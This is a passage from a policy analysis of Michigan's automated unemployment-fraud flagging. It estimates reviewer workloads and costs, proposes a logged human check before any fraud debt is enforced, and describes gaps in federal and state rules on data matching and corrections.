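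Early flags can do harm too if nobody has time to resolve them. Michigan's system flagged 540,000 of 1.7 million claims for possible fraud in the first months of the pandemic and froze payments for weeks or months, Bridge Michigan reported. Tonya Bosman said she had tried more than 30 times to upload documents proving her identity. Reviewing that many flags would have taken a staff that no state has on hand:

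reviewers needed for a year = flags × hours per flag ÷ 1,500 hours

Checking 540,000 flags in a year would take 180 reviewers at half an hour per flag, or 720 at two hours. The cost argument therefore holds for emergencies. But the shortage of reviewers is also a reason to flag fewer people, and to start with the claims that most resemble known fraud, because a flag that stays unresolved for months delays money an honest claimant needs for rent.

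The caseload is much more manageable in normal times. The agency opened 30,938 cases for investigation in most of 2023, up from 7,782 in 2019. Spending two hours on each 2023 case would occupy about 41 reviewers for a year. By October 2023 the agency had added nearly 50 temporary employees to its Investigations Division, partly with a $2.6 million federal grant. At an assumed $50 an hour, the reviews would cost about $3.1 million. The agency imposed $12.5 million in fraud penalties in those cases, apart from the benefits it sought to recover. It won't collect all of that, and some cases need more than two hours, but checking still appears affordable.

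More effort also seems to produce more evidence. The agency said its improved attempts to reach employers had a "profound impact" on how they responded to its questions. This is only modest support for the claim, because the agency was describing its own work and gave no response rate.

Recent fraud figures are better for the agency, though hard to interpret. It reported paying only $6,537 to imposters in 2022, out of about $628 million in benefits, but the $6,537 can include only payments to imposters it identified. The response also says that 99.54% of Michigan's imposter fraud occurred in the first 90 days of the pandemic, and that 0.46% of benefits paid in the following year involved likely imposters. The two percentages add up to exactly 100, so they may be shares of a single total, one of which the agency described incorrectly. Either way, the worst losses came during a few weeks when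 neither the filter nor the investigators were in place.

States can't rely on other investigators to do this checking. The Labor Department's inspector general had fewer than 140 criminal investigators for more than 190,000 unemployment fraud matters, about 1,360 each, and generally accepted Michigan cases only if they involved more than $250,000. If the state agency doesn't check a $3,000 fraud accusation, probably nobody will until the claimant appeals.

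### A specification for a check before enforcement

Together, the existing rules contain most of what a workable check needs. This version combines them and fills the gaps that earlier cases exposed. It applies before an agency records a debt and doesn't interrupt benefits the person is still drawing.

| Part of the check | Minimum requirement |
|---|---|
| Records on pay | Payslips or employer records that show pay for the weeks in dispute. A quarterly average or a second database does not count. |
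| Records on intent | The claim form as she submitted it and her own explanation. A missing reply does not count as evidence. |
| Another agency's flag | The file behind the flag, or confirmation from someone who has read it |
| Contact | A notice with the weeks, amounts and reasons, followed by a second method if she does not answer or the letter comes back |
| Reviewer | A named employee who is free to reject the flag without a manager's approval |
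| Result | Confirmed, cleared or unknown. An unknown result means no debt and no penalty. |
| Power to stop | The software cannot create a balance until the reviewer signs, and one entry stops every later collection step |
| Log | The records opened, the people contacted, the dates and the reasons, under a case number that stays with the debt |
| Audit | An outside body rechecks a random sample of both confirmed and cleared cases |

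In Dana's case, the reviewer would write a short log entry saying that she had opened the shop's payroll report, found no pay for the weeks Dana claimed and cleared the flag. If Dana's refund were later at risk because another office had kept the old balance, anyone with the case number could find that entry.

The agency could use a lighter version of the rule for the non-fraud overpayments that federal guidance already lets software determine. The audit should still include those cases, because an employer can enter the wrong week and a claimant who never saw the notice can't point out the error.

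The software has to be built from the beginning with a way to stop enforcement, because an examiner's decision to halt a single case has little effect if the system can't carry it out. When a court ordered Michigan to pause collection of pandemic overpayments, the agency and its contractor spent most of a year changing MiDAS to comply, and the changes affected more than 1.8 million claimants.

The rule for unknown results is the most expensive requirement because it lets some people who hid their wages avoid enforcement. An agency could reduce that loss by asking employers for weekly wage figures while the claim is still open.

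### Which rules lack enforcement

The matching law relies mainly on agencies to police one another. An agency that supplies data must stop if it has reason to believe that the recipient isn't verifying matches or giving notice. It also can't renew a matching agreement unless the recipient certifies its own compliance with the terms. But the supplier may have no way of learning about a claimant whose payments stopped too soon, and cutting off the data might prevent further mistakes without restoring the payments she lost.

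Data Integrity Boards must review matching programs every year and report violations. Their members are senior officials of the agency that runs the match or supplies data for it. The agency's inspector general sits on the board but may not chair it. Before approving a program, a board must also normally see a cost-benefit analysis showing that the match is likely to save money. It would be useful to add a count of how many matches proved wrong when someone checked them.

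The Privacy Act, which includes the matching law, also contains a version of the traceable correction that Michigan lacked. When a federal agency corrects a disputed record, it must inform the other bodies to which it disclosed that record, if it kept an account of the disclosure. This duty does not apply to a state agency that sends a wrong debt to an employer or a collector.

The Labor Department has a stronger tool: it can withhold a state's administrative grants. Its threat to withhold $100 million from Michigan helped get thousands of cases reopened. The department can't easily make this threat often, because the grants pay for the examiners who would check the records. It also declines to certify vendors' software before a state uses it, though it may find a violation afterwards. A state can therefore buy another system like MiDAS and learn that it breaks the rules only after the accusations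 have been sent.

The federal letter does not seem to have changed practice everywhere. In November 2023, eight years after the letter, NELP wrote that many states still commonly labeled most overpayments as fraud with little evidence of intent. NELP campaigns for workers and gave no count of states, so its claim is a reason for the department to audit fraud findings but does not show how many are wrong.

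Michigan's section 62 is the easiest of these rules to break unnoticed. It sets no penalty for issuing a fraud finding that nobody examined, and it doesn't require a judge to cancel such a finding. The agency must send legislators an annual report on low-income waivers, with the number of applications, approvals and denials and the reasons for each denial, but the section requires no similar report on fraud findings.

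The legislature could fix much of this by making a fraud debt uncollectible unless the log of the check is attached. Judge Boyd took a similar approach in Barrid Green's bankruptcy, when he refused to treat the agency's finding as settled because nobody could show who had examined the case or how. Most people with a garnishment order don't get a trial where someone asks about this, as Green did, so the employer or tax office that receives the order would need to see the log before taking any money.
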